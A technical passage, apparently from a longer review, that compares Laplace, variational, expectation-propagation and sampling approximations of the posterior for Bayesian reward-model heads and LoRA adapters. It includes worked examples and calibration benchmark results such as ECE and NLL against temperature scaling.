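instead of p(1 − p)δδᵀ, so comparisons appear to inform features that both answers share. Reduce adds the two output gradients, which are equal and opposite at the head, and gives no curvature there at all.

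The earlier two-weight example shows the size of the error. Answer a has features (3, 1), answer b has (3, 0), and a wins three times. The table gives standard deviations under the two versions of the Laplace approximation.

| | Curvature from δδᵀ | Each answer as a separate row |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the shared feature | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| Reward of answer a | 6.13 | 1.37 |
| Difference in rewards | 1.26 | 1.50 |

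Without the cross terms, the shared weight seems well determined, while the difference comes out slightly too uncertain.

This error can arise with the published methods. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues sums outer products of individual activation and gradient vectors, so applying it unchanged to both answers would drop the cross terms, and their 2024 paper specifies no separate rule for pairs. The laplace-torch example flattens the two answers into separate rows before the first layer, which would also drop the cross terms with any backend that sums over rows. According to laplace-torch's *laplace.baselaplace* documentation, reward modelling supports only Kronecker-factored and diagonal curvature, so users of this option cannot switch to a full matrix. A simple check is to fit the two-weight example and see whether the variance of the shared weight stays at its prior value of 4.

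Covariance between answers can also be lost at prediction time. The 2024 reward model of Yang and colleagues gives each answer a Gaussian reward with its own variance and subtracts a penalty based on that variance. Like *RewardUQ*, it keeps no covariance between answers. The software for the 2023 paper, documented in *Bayesian Lora*, returns a covariance among the outputs for one input. A reward model has only one output, so this covariance is a single variance.

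This omission is easy to repair because laplace-torch can return the joint covariance of all inputs in a batch, though the option is off by default. Other implementations can subtract the two gradients before applying Σ, with no additional backward pass. In the 2023 experiments on multiple-choice questions, formulas that ignored the covariance between class scores sometimes predicted worse than sampling the scores jointly.

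### Where the approximations go wrong

An adapter with two weights, a and b, illustrates several of the approximations. Suppose the reward difference is the product ab, each weight has the prior N(0, 4), and the same side wins three comparisons. The posterior then has two peaks, at a = b = 1.55 and a = b = −1.55, which give the same rewards, with a difference of 2.40.

| Posterior for the reward difference | Mean | Standard deviation | Mass below 0 |
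|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3.7 | 3.5 | 5% |
| Laplace with the true Hessian, linearised | 2.4 | 2.1 | 13% |
| Gauss-Newton, linearised | 2.4 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Gauss-Newton, separate blocks for a and b, linearised | 2.4 | 2.4 | 16% |
| Gauss-Newton, sampling a and b | 0.8 | 3.4 | 31% |

The first approximation, using a single peak, loses more accuracy here than it did at the head, because the product of two uncertain weights has a long tail that a Gaussian at the peak misses. Leaving out the second peak does no harm in itself, since it gives the same rewards. Real adapters have a continuous version of this symmetry. For any invertible 8 × 8 matrix R, replacing B with BR⁻¹ and A with RA leaves BA unchanged, so the likelihood is flat along 64 directions for each adapted matrix.

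This choice affects the prior. In the small example, doubling a and halving b keeps the reward the same but multiplies the prior variance of the linearised reward difference by 2.1. The scaling problem that Pal and Rai found in ReLU networks also occurs inside each adapter.

The trained weights may also not be at a peak of the posterior. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned without weight decay and chose λ afterwards, so the prior had no influence on where training ended. As training continues and predicted probabilities approach 1, the curvature shrinks. At a reward difference of 10, a comparison has a weight of 0.000045 in the curvature. The width of the posterior therefore depends on when training stopped.

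Gauss-Newton curvature omits a term proportional to 1 − p, so the omission matters most for comparisons that the model predicts badly. In the table, the omission reduces the standard deviation from 2.1 to 1.9.

Kronecker factors add several errors, some of which widen the posterior while others narrow it. Treating a and b as independent widens it here, and so does keeping only ten components of a large factor. Losing the cross terms between two answers can make the posterior much too narrow along shared features. Replacing a sum of products with a product of sums can err in either direction, because it ignores which activations occurred with which gradients. Yang and colleagues also tried a purely diagonal curvature, which drops still more correlations, and found no consistent improvement in calibration.

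The last approximation, linearisation, rules out any skew in the reward. Sampling the weights and running the real network can give worse results, as the last row of the table shows, even though it seems more faithful. The Gaussian is wide along the flat direction, where a rises as b falls. Small moves in that direction barely change ab, but a large move along the same straight line leaves the curve of equivalent weights and lowers the product. Linearisation avoids this false drop. Yang and colleagues also use linearised prediction, citing earlier studies that found it more effective than sampling weights.

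### What it costs

Fitting requires one forward and backward pass over the training data to collect the factors. In the 2023 experiments, ten such passes lengthened fine-tuning by 2% to 14% and raised peak memory by 1% to 4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single pass would add about 1% to the time. However, their fine-tuning run went through the 1,119 questions of ARC-Challenge about 36 times, whereas a reward model may be trained on each comparison only once. A fairer guide for reward models is the time per epoch. Based on their timings for the two ARC datasets, one curvature pass takes roughly a tenth to a fifth as long as an epoch, which is still practical.

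The adapters lose their advantage at prediction time. A head needs only a dot product and a triangular solve, whereas Laplace-LoRA needs the gradient of every answer's reward, which takes a backward pass through the network. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a 500-token answer, the backward pass takes about 4 trillion multiplications, on top of a similar number for the forward pass. Applying the stored factors adds only some 40 million. Picking the best of 16 answers takes 16 backward passes, each of which requires keeping the intermediate activations in memory.

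*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and memory needed for prediction with classifiers built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Laplace-LoRA was slower than a plain adapter, and its peak memory grew much faster with model size than that of any other method tested. The overhead should be somewhat smaller for a reward model, because it has one output to differentiate instead of several.

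Restricting the posterior to the top layers would shorten the backward pass. For the top 8 of 32 layers, it would be about a quarter as long. Yang and colleagues tried the top 8, 16 and 24 layers and saw no clear trend, although using more than 8 usually improved the log-likelihood.

With few comparisons, a developer can avoid Kronecker factors altogether. Let K be the matrix with entries DᵢDⱼᵀ, k the vector with entries DᵢDᵀ for a new pair, and W the diagonal matrix of the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Then

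DΣDᵀ = [DDᵀ − kᵀ(λW⁻¹ + K)⁻¹k]/λ.

This is the full Gauss-Newton result, including the cross terms and all correlations between layers. For 2,000 comparisons, K is small and the stored gradients take about 34 GB, but they would take about a terabyte for 62,000. The factored version also looks weakest on small datasets. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that a poor Hessian approximation explains its weak results in active learning, which starts from only ten labelled examples.

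## How close the approximations come to the exact posterior

Comparing an approximation with the exact posterior tests whether it is faithful to the stated model, which assumes Bradley-Terry choices, a Gaussian prior and fixed features. The comparison can't show whether that model describes people's choices. Error in held-out predictions combines errors from the approximation and the model, so a separate check on the approximation is still useful.

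### Error bounds for many weights

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem is the basic justification for a Gaussian approximation. If choices follow the model and the number of weights stays fixed as comparisons accumulate, the total variation distance between the posterior and a Gaussian approaches zero, and the prior stops mattering. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. After three wins, the Laplace approximation is 0.066 from the exact posterior. They differ most on the probability that the weight is above about 2.6, which is 33% under the exact posterior and 26% under Laplace.

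A reward head has thousands of weights, so a result for a fixed number of weights is not enough. *Tight Bounds on the Laplace Approximation Accuracy in High Dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) lets the number of weights d grow with the number of data points n. The Laplace error splits into a leading term L, at most a constant times d/√n, and a remainder of order d²/n. L depends only on the second and third derivatives of the log posterior at its peak. In the three-win example, L is 0.071, close to the true distance of 0.066.

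Earlier proofs that the Laplace approximation is accurate required the number of observations, n, to be much larger than d³, where d is the number of parameters. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2022) reduces the requirement from d³ to d² and gives an error bound that users can compute from their own data. One of its examples is logistic regression with a Gaussian prior, the same model as a reward head.

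For a head with d = 4,096 and n = 62,000, d/√n is about 16, and the older rate √(d³/n) is about 1,050. Total variation never exceeds 1, so neither rate gives a useful bound unless its constant is very small. It would take 16.8 million comparisons to reduce d/√n to 1, and 1.7 billion to reduce it to 0.1.

The rate cannot be improved in general. Katsevich shows that for logistic regression the error can also be at least a constant times d/√n. This result assumes independent Gaussian features, a flat prior, true weights of bounded length and outcomes that follow the model. The proof is complete for an idealised posterior that replaces each outcome with its average, but for real outcomes it relies partly on calculating L numerically.

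However, total variation over all the weights is a much stricter standard than most uses of a reward head require. Suppose an approximation has the right covariance, but its mean is off by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent directions. The total variation distance is 0.02 in any one of those directions but 0.89 over all of them together. A reward difference depends on a single direction, δ, so its error will usually be near the smaller figure. If δ lines up with the overall error, however, the mean is off by 3.2 standard deviations in that direction.

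Developers can also estimate L for their own data. Write gᵢⱼ = δᵢᵀH⁻¹δⱼ and cᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ), where H is the Laplace Hessian and pᵢ the fitted probability of the observed choice. In this notation, Katsevich's closed-form bound is

L² ≤ ⅛ ∑ᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ(⅓gᵢⱼ³ + ½gᵢⱼgᵢᵢgⱼⱼ).

The double sum requires about 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications for the head above, which take a couple of seconds on the hardware assumed earlier. It gives 0.17 for the three-win example, so it is somewhat loose.

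The third derivatives are useful for correcting the approximation as well as for judging it. Katsevich's follow-up, *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023), derives a correction for skew and bounds the errors in the mean and covariance separately. The standard first-order correction moves the mean from ŵ to

ŵ − ½H⁻¹ ∑ᵢ cᵢgᵢᵢδᵢ.

This correction changes the mean after three wins from 1.76 to 2.10, compared with an exact value of 2.05. It needs only one variance per training comparison, so it fixes the largest fault in the Laplace approximation with little computation. It is not guaranteed to help at d/√n = 16, where a developer would have to check it against samples.

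### Correlated features and separable choices

The prior reduces the effective dimension of a head with 4,096 weights. In directions where feature differences are small, the data add little curvature and the posterior stays close to the Gaussian prior, so a Gaussian approximation is accurate there. The strong correlation between a language model's features does not reduce the effective dimension by itself. An invertible linear change of coordinates can remove the correlation, and as Katsevich notes, such a change does not affect the Laplace approximation.

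A common definition of effective dimension is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions, where h is the curvature from the data and λ is the curvature from the prior. A direction counts as almost 1 if the data dominate and almost 0 if the prior does. Suppose λ = 1 and the data's curvature in the j-th direction is 10,000/j². The 4,096 weights then have an effective dimension of about 154.

Spokoiny proved a bound in terms of the effective dimension, d_eff, which Katsevich summarises as a constant times √(d_eff³/n). With 62,000 comparisons, the square root is below 1 only if d_eff is below about 40. For an effective dimension of 154 it is 7.7, so the bound is still uninformative. If d_eff could replace d in the newer d/√n rate, the result would be 0.62, but Katsevich's theorem uses the full dimension. Kasprzak and colleagues add that the effective dimension rises towards d as data accumulate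 under a fixed prior. More comparisons therefore increase the number of weights the data inform, as well as the information about each weight.

Choices are separable when some weight vector predicts all of them correctly. If annotators chose by coin toss and the feature differences were in general position, n comparisons would be separable with probability one half when n = 2d, where d is the width of the head. For a head of width 4,096, that is 8,192 comparisons. With far fewer comparisons, separability is almost certain, and real preferences make it even more likely. When the choices are separable, the likelihood has no finite maximum, so theorems that assume a flat prior do not apply.

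A Gaussian prior keeps the weights finite, but the Laplace approximation can still be poor. With three wins and a very weak prior, the posterior resembles the positive half of the prior. Its mean grows in proportion to the prior's standard deviation, while its peak grows only logarithmically. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 2 to 10 gives these results:

| Prior standard deviation of 10 | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a fourth win |
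|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8.9 | 5.9 | 0.97 |
| Laplace | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.81 |
| Variational Pólya-Gamma | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.99 |

The Laplace approximation gives a 17% probability that the losing side is really better, while the exact posterior gives 0.6%. Laplace's predictions are too cautious, and the variational method's are too confident.

### Measured accuracy on small datasets

The theory guarantees little at this scale, so experiments matter more. *Leave Pima Indians alone* (Chopin and Ridgway, 2015) compares approximations for logistic and probit regression with a very long run of Gibbs sampling. It reports marginal accuracy, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the approximate and Gibbs marginals for a single coefficient. Two Gaussians of equal width whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation have an accuracy of 0.96. By this measure, the Laplace approximation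 scores 0.93 in the original three-win example.

Their strongest method was expectation propagation (EP), which also fits a Gaussian. EP replaces each likelihood term σ(wᵀδᵢ) with a Gaussian-shaped factor. To improve a factor, it swaps the true term back into the current approximation, computes the mean and variance of the result, and adjusts the factor so that the overall Gaussian matches them. It cycles through the comparisons until the factors stop changing. Each step needs only one-dimensional integrals, because the true term depends on w only through wᵀδᵢ.

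The first experiments used eight datasets, with 32 to 2,015 rows and 3 to 52 coefficients. With a logistic likelihood and a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior, EP had a marginal accuracy of about 0.99 for every coefficient. Laplace was usually less accurate, but EP took at most seven times as long. Three harder datasets had 61 to 180 coefficients, and two of them had strongly correlated predictors. EP was again more accurate than Laplace on these datasets, this time with a probit likelihood and a Gaussian prior. Its accuracy began to drop only on the dataset with 180 coefficients and 400 rows.

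Chopin and Ridgway also used the fitted Gaussians for importance sampling, which draws from an approximation and reweights the draws to match the exact posterior. If the approximation were perfect, every draw would have the same weight. On the seven datasets with at most 25 coefficients, 500,000 draws from the EP Gaussian were as informative as between 74% and 99.5% of that number of exact draws. With 52 coefficients the figure fell to 21%, and on the three harder datasets it collapsed. Small errors in individual coefficients added up to a large joint error, as the theory predicts. Importance sampling from a Gaussian is therefore unlikely to give a reference posterior for a head with 4,096 weights.

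The gap between Laplace and EP widens when there are about as many unknowns as data points, the case Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) studied in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*. A Gaussian process classifier puts a correlated Gaussian prior directly on the scores of the data points. A Bayesian reward head does the same for reward differences, with prior covariance δᵢᵀδⱼ/λ. Kuss and Rasmussen used a more flexible covariance, so their results are most relevant to a head with more weights than comparisons.

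The failure of Laplace has a geometric explanation. In high dimensions, nearly all the mass of a Gaussian prior lies in a thin shell far from the origin. The likelihood removes the parts of the shell that contradict the labels, so the posterior mean moves out into what remains, but the posterior peak stays near the origin. Laplace's Gaussian is centred at the peak, so it overlaps regions that the data have ruled out. For one image in a task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s, Laplace gave a class 18% probability, while EP, in agreement with sampling, gave it less than 0.1%.

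The next table gives their results from ten-fold cross-validation. Information is the average gain, in bits per case, over guessing from the class frequencies. A perfect classifier would score about 1 when the classes are balanced.

| Dataset | Laplace error | EP error | Laplace information | EP information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 8.8% | 8.0% | 0.591 | 0.661 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.804 | 0.805 |
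| Pima diabetes | 22.8% | 22.6% | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| Crabs | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 |
| Sonar | 15.4% | 13.9% | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| Digits, 3 or 5 | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.849 | 0.902 |

The error rates are similar because they depend only on the sign of the mean score. On the crabs dataset, Laplace made exactly as many errors as EP, but it lost a quarter of the information because its predicted probabilities were too close to 50%. On the two medical datasets, it lost almost none. The prior settings were chosen separately for each method, so the differences reflect those settings as well as the posterior approximation.

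Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, added two variational methods and the logistic likelihood. One method finds the best Gaussian under the ordinary ELBO. The other replaces each likelihood term with a quadratic lower bound, which in the logistic case is the Jaakkola-Jordan bound that Durante and Rigon traced to Pólya-Gamma variables. When the posterior was far from Gaussian, the methods differed as follows:

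| Method | Predictions compared with sampling | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Much too cautious | 1 |
| EP | Very close | 10 |
| Ordinary ELBO | Slightly overconfident | 150 |
| Quadratic bound | Strongly overconfident | 8 |

Sampling took more than 500 times as long as Laplace. The running times come from one Matlab implementation and would not carry over directly to a reward head, where gradients of the ordinary ELBO take little compute. When Nickisch and Rasmussen chose prior settings that made the posterior nearly Gaussian, the four methods gave similar answers. Laplace's caution and the quadratic bound's overconfidence match the three-win example with the wide prior.

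EP is therefore a serious alternative to the methods usually proposed for reward heads. Updating the covariance after every comparison would take about 2 × 10¹² multiplications per pass for the head above. A parallel version updates it once per pass and takes about as much computation as an iteration of the variational Pólya-Gamma method. The main drawback is that EP has no general proof of convergence, although Kuss and Rasmussen never saw it fail to converge in the probit model. It is also unclear how accurate EP is with thousands of weights, since the largest linear model in these experiments had 180.

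### How quickly the Pólya-Gamma sampler converges

Long runs of the Pólya-Gamma sampler could settle such questions if the sampler reached the posterior in a reasonable time. *Analysis of the Pólya-Gamma block Gibbs sampler* (2017) reports that Choi and Hobert proved in 2013 that the sampler is uniformly ergodic under a Gaussian prior, so its distance from the posterior shrinks at least geometrically, at a rate that does not depend on the starting point. *Geometric ergodicity of Polya-Gamma Gibbs sampler for Bayesian logistic regression* (2018) shows that convergence is also geometric under a flat prior whenever the posterior is proper. Separable choices make that posterior improper, so a reward head needs a proper prior for the sampler too.

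Neither result establishes how long to run the sampler. According to Lee and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Mixing of Data Augmentation Algorithms*, the guaranteed rate in Choi and Hobert's proof deteriorates exponentially as n or d grows. Lee and Zhang prove a far better bound. In the notation of a reward head, the number of sweeps needed is at most proportional to the largest eigenvalue of ∑ᵢδᵢδᵢᵀ divided by λ, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the accuracy required. For independent, suitably scaled features, this bound is proportional to n. At a tenth of a second each, 62,000 sweeps take under two hours, though the constant of proportionality could make the run considerably longer or shorter. Correlated features weaken the guarantee because they raise the largest eigenvalue.

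Johndrow, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Inefficiency of Data Augmentation for Large Sample Imbalanced Data*, found that the sampler is very slow for a model with only an intercept when exactly one of n outcomes is a success. They prove that the spectral gap, which is inversely related to the number of sweeps needed, shrinks at least as fast as (log n)^5.5/√n. At n = 62,000, the logarithmic factor is so large that the bound is uninformative, but their measurements show the slowness clearly. The table gives the number of independent draws equivalent to 10,000 draws from the sampler.

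| n, with one success | Pólya-Gamma | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Random-walk Metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,615 | 2,286 | 947 |
| 100 | 344 | 2,051 | 961 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1,975 | 684 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 1,976 | 759 |

The cause is that the sampler's steps are too small for the width of the posterior. One success gives little information about how negative the intercept is, so the posterior stays wide as n grows, but each sweep draws the intercept from a Gaussian whose width shrinks like 1/√n. Raising the successes to 10 in 100,000 barely helped. *Ultimate Pólya Gamma Samplers* (2020) redesigns the augmentation to handle imbalanced data.

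Always listing the winner first makes every outcome a success, but this imbalance comes only from the order of the answers and does not slow the sampler. Swapping the answers in a pair changes both the sign of δ and the recorded outcome, which leaves the likelihood and every step of the sampler unchanged. The model also has no intercept, so there is no separate weight whose sampling could be slowed by a lopsided count of first-place wins.

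The main danger is a feature that predicts the winner almost perfectly. Suppose one feature differs by 1 in each of 10,000 pairs, all other features are equal within each pair, and the answer with the higher value wins 9,999 times. The model is then exactly Johndrow and colleagues' model, with the feature's weight as the intercept.

In milder cases, the correlation between successive draws is easy to estimate. It is roughly 1 − p(1 − p)/θ, where θ is the Pólya-Gamma weight, in a direction where the data dominate the prior and the reward differences are all of similar size. This gives 0.15 for a reward difference of 1, 0.45 for 2, 0.70 for 3 and 0.93 for 5. For the earlier weight whose 100 comparisons split 99 to 1, the correlation is about 0.84, so 10,000 sweeps are equivalent to at most 900 independent draws. For the weight with a 50–50 split, successive draws are uncorrelated. The sampler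 should therefore work well for a head trained mostly on close comparisons. If the head was trained on many obvious comparisons, the draws of the largest reward differences need checking because they will be the slowest to converge.

A generic sampler may be the better source of a reference posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves, and the table above shows that imbalance did not affect it. For the head considered here, one gradient takes about 500 million multiplications, at least a thousand times fewer than a Gibbs sweep. Chopin and Ridgway found that specialised Gibbs samplers did not clearly beat generic ones even in the probit case, which favours Gibbs. They also warn that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is hard to tune, and they could not get it to work well on their three harder datasets. A variant that sets path lengths automatically ran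 on all three.

### The three-win example, method by method

The table collects the results for the original example, with a prior standard deviation of 2, and adds EP. Overlap is Chopin and Ridgway's marginal accuracy.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Fourth win | Mass below 0 | Mass above 4.11 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.05 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 4.7% | 7.1% | 1 |
| Laplace | 1.76 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 8.2% | 3.2% | 0.93 |
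| Variational Pólya-Gamma | 1.88 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 4.6% | 2.3% | 0.93 |
| VBLL, Jensen bound | 2.15 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 2.8% | 4.1% | 0.89 |
| VBLL, ordinary ELBO | 2.04 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 0.95 |
| EP | 2.05 | 1.31 | 0.83 | 5.9% | 5.8% | 0.95 |

The Pólya-Gamma sampler converges to the result in the first row, and Laplace-LoRA reduces to the method in the second row when only the head is uncertain. The ordinary ELBO and EP give almost identical results here.

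## Held-out tests of calibration and cost

A close match to the exact posterior does not guarantee good predictions, so developers also test reward models on comparisons kept out of training.

### Expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if events that it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin:

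ECE = ∑ₘ (nₘ/n) |frequencyₘ − average predictionₘ|.

Suppose we test a reward model on 100 held-out pairs. In 60 of them, it gives the higher-scored answer a 90% chance of being preferred, and annotators prefer that answer 48 times, or 80%. In the other 40, it gives the higher-scored answer a 60% chance, and annotators prefer that answer 26 times, or 65%. The gaps between predicted and observed rates are 0.10 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the pairs, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

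Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so if the code predicts whether the first answer wins, the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. The "ECE" is then just the average probability given to the losing answer, which is 0.34 in this example. It can be lower for an overconfident model than for a calibrated one. If annotators had agreed with the model 54 times out of 60 and 24 times out of 40, the model would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.30. If it had made the same choices with complete certainty, it would have been wrong about 22 of the 100 pairs but received a better score of 0.22.

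*RewardUQ* avoids the problem by entering every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite outcomes. The bin at 0.9 then contains 48 wins and 12 losses, the bin at 0.1 contains 12 wins and 48 losses, and the ECE is 0.08 again.

Even a correctly computed ECE does not measure how informative the predictions are. With both orders in the data, exactly half of the outcomes are wins, so a model that answers 50% every time has an ECE of zero. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) also reflects how informative the predictions are. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives an NLL of 0.69, while the model in the example gets 0.59. For questions with four choices, uniform guessing gives 1.39.

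### Calibration of the bounds

A predicted win probability can be accurate even when its uncertainty estimate is useless. *RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty separately, using the upper and lower bounds that each method puts on the win probability. Its expected bound calibration error (EBCE) counts only violations. For lower bounds, a violation is the amount by which the average bound in a bin exceeds the observed win frequency. Upper bounds give the same total, because an upper bound of 94% for one answer is a lower bound of 6% for the other.

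In the example, suppose the 90% predictions have bounds of 85% and 94%, and the 60% predictions have bounds of 50% and 70%. The lower bound of 85% is 0.05 above the observed 80%. This gap applies to 60 of the 200 entries, and no other lower bound is too high, so the EBCE is 0.05 × 60/200 = 0.015.

A low EBCE is weak evidence that bounds are useful. Bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair have an EBCE of zero. A method with no uncertainty estimate, whose bounds both equal the prediction, has an EBCE of exactly half its ECE, because a prediction that is too high for one answer is too low for the other, and each type of bound counts only one of these errors. Its EBCE would be 0.04 in the example, and close to zero for a model with well-calibrated predictions.

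Averaging within bins also hides errors. Suppose annotators would choose the favoured answer 80% of the time for half the pairs in a bin, and always for the rest. A lower bound of 85% then passes because the average is 90%, even though the bound is wrong for half the pairs.

### Temperature scaling

The standard baseline for calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted number T. For a reward model, the win probability becomes σ((r_a − r_b)/T), and the developer chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out comparisons. This takes almost no computation and never changes which answer the model prefers.

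Like temperature scaling, MacKay's formula for a Bayesian head divides the mean reward difference, in this case by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the posterior variance for that pair. If every pair had the same variance, temperature scaling could reproduce the Bayesian predictions exactly. The posterior can therefore give better probabilities than a fitted temperature only if s² tends to be larger for pairs whose reward difference the model estimates less accurately.

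Temperature scaling can also make an underconfident model more confident, since T can be below 1, whereas MacKay's divisor is never below 1. But temperature scaling needs labelled comparisons beyond the training set, and a temperature fitted to one kind of prompt may be wrong for another.

### Laplace-LoRA in 2023

The original evidence for Laplace-LoRA comes from classifiers. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LlaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model, on six sets of multiple-choice or true-false questions. They stopped after 5,000 steps and chose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, without a validation set. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with Laplace approximations over the output layer's adapter alone and over all the adapters. ECE is in per cent.

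| Benchmark | ECE, ordinary | ECE, output layer | ECE, all adapters | NLL, ordinary | NLL, output layer | NLL, all adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

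On the sixth benchmark, ARC-Challenge, Laplace over all adapters cut the NLL from 3.28 to 0.88. Accuracy changed little. On small WinoGrande, for example, it was 67.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 67.3% with Laplace. WinoGrande questions have two choices, so the ordinary model's NLL of 3.15 was far worse than a coin toss would score. The model answered two thirds of the questions correctly but was nearly certain of many wrong answers.

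Treating only the output layer as uncertain, as reward-head methods do, worked better when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training data set aside for choosing λ. They also used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. On medium WinoGrande, output-layer Laplace then had an ECE of 3.8%, compared with 4.8% for Laplace over all adapters. Ordinary fine-tuning was still badly overconfident, with an ECE of 24.9%, so the change of checkpoint does not explain the improvement. Much of the earlier weakness probably came from the choice of λ. A reward-model developer with tens of thousands of comparisons can easily spare some to tune it.

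In the same experiment, temperature scaling reduced the NLL on small WinoGrande from 2.75 to 0.68, while Laplace over all adapters reached 0.66. Across the six benchmarks, Laplace's NLL was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than that of temperature scaling, and its ECE was lower on five. On most benchmarks, temperature scaling achieved nearly all of Laplace's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning by fitting a single number.

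Yang and colleagues also took the model they had fine-tuned on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA and tested it on harder academic subjects. In law, Laplace over all adapters reduced the ECE from 35.2% to 24.7% and the NLL from 2.12 to 1.74. Uniform guessing among the four choices would give an NLL of 1.39, so the corrected model still did worse than guessing. It also did worse than guessing in engineering and health, but slightly better in computer science, with an NLL of 1.35. Laplace reduced the overconfidence in every subject but left much of it in place.

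### A wider comparison on newer models

In June 2026, Samplawski and colleagues released Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark that compares ways of making LoRA adapters Bayesian. They criticise earlier tests for using questions that pretrained models could already answer. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 38.7% to 84.2% on a new task, working out the output of a logic circuit.

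Their text experiments use Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. Besides Laplace-LoRA, temperature scaling and ensembles of ten adapters, they include three methods designed for adapters:

- BLoB learns a variational Gaussian over the weights of the adapter matrix A during fine-tuning.
- ScalaBL learns a Gaussian over only r numbers per adapted layer, where r is the adapter's rank.
- TFB adds noise to a finished adapter, and increases it as far as possible without noticeably worsening the fit to the training data.

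The table gives ECE in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over four runs. The number of training questions is in brackets, and the last four columns cover nested subsets of WinoGrande.

| Method | ARC-Challenge (1,119) | OpenBookQA (4,957) | WinoGrande (160) | WinoGrande (640) | WinoGrande (2,558) | WinoGrande (10,234) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 7.9 | 5.6 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
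| Temperature scaling | 2.8 | 3.3 | 13.2 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 6.5 | 5.7 | 25.2 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 42.9 | 7.1 | 17.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 3.0 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 3.6 | 2.6 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

Temperature scaling was competitive with the best Bayesian methods on ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and the two smallest WinoGrande sets. On those two WinoGrande sets, which have 160 and 640 training questions, it had the lowest NLL of all nine methods tested. On the smallest set its NLL was 0.64, compared with 0.65 for Laplace-LoRA, 0.72 for BLoB and 3.03 for the ordinary adapter.

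That comparison gives temperature scaling an advantage, because the WinoGrande validation set has 30,164 questions. Someone with only 160 training labels would not have 30,000 more for calibration, although fitting a single temperature takes far fewer. Even with that much validation data, temperature scaling left an ECE of 13%, which is odd. The validation questions came from a part of WinoGrande that none of the four training sets used, so they may differ from the test questions.

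The differences between the methods shrink as the amount of data grows. With 10,234 questions, all nine methods had NLLs between 0.34 and 0.39, and Laplace-LoRA had the lowest. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model knows little about the task and training data are scarce.

A result from the 0.6-billion-parameter model shows why ECE is not enough on its own. With 640 WinoGrande questions, BLoB had the lowest ECE of any method, at 1.6%. But its accuracy was 50.1% and its NLL was 0.694, so it had learned to answer "50%" to every question. Laplace-LoRA had a worse ECE, at 6.3%, but answered 57.4% of the questions correctly.

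### Why Laplace-LoRA was erratic

Laplace-LoRA's ECE of 42.9% on ARC-Challenge is a different failure from the usual overconfidence. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 12 percentage points. The rest must be underconfidence. The problem also grew with the size of the model:

| Model size (parameters) | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
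| Laplace-LoRA, ECE on ARC-Challenge | 5.7% | 18.3% | 31.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Temperature scaling, ECE on ARC-Challenge | 8.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

A likely explanation is that long training removed the curvature. Each run used 20,000 training examples, or about 18 passes through the 1,119 ARC-Challenge training questions, enough for a large model to memorise the answers and become almost certain of them. Without that curvature, the posterior stays almost as wide as the prior, and averaging over it pulls predictions towards uniform guessing.

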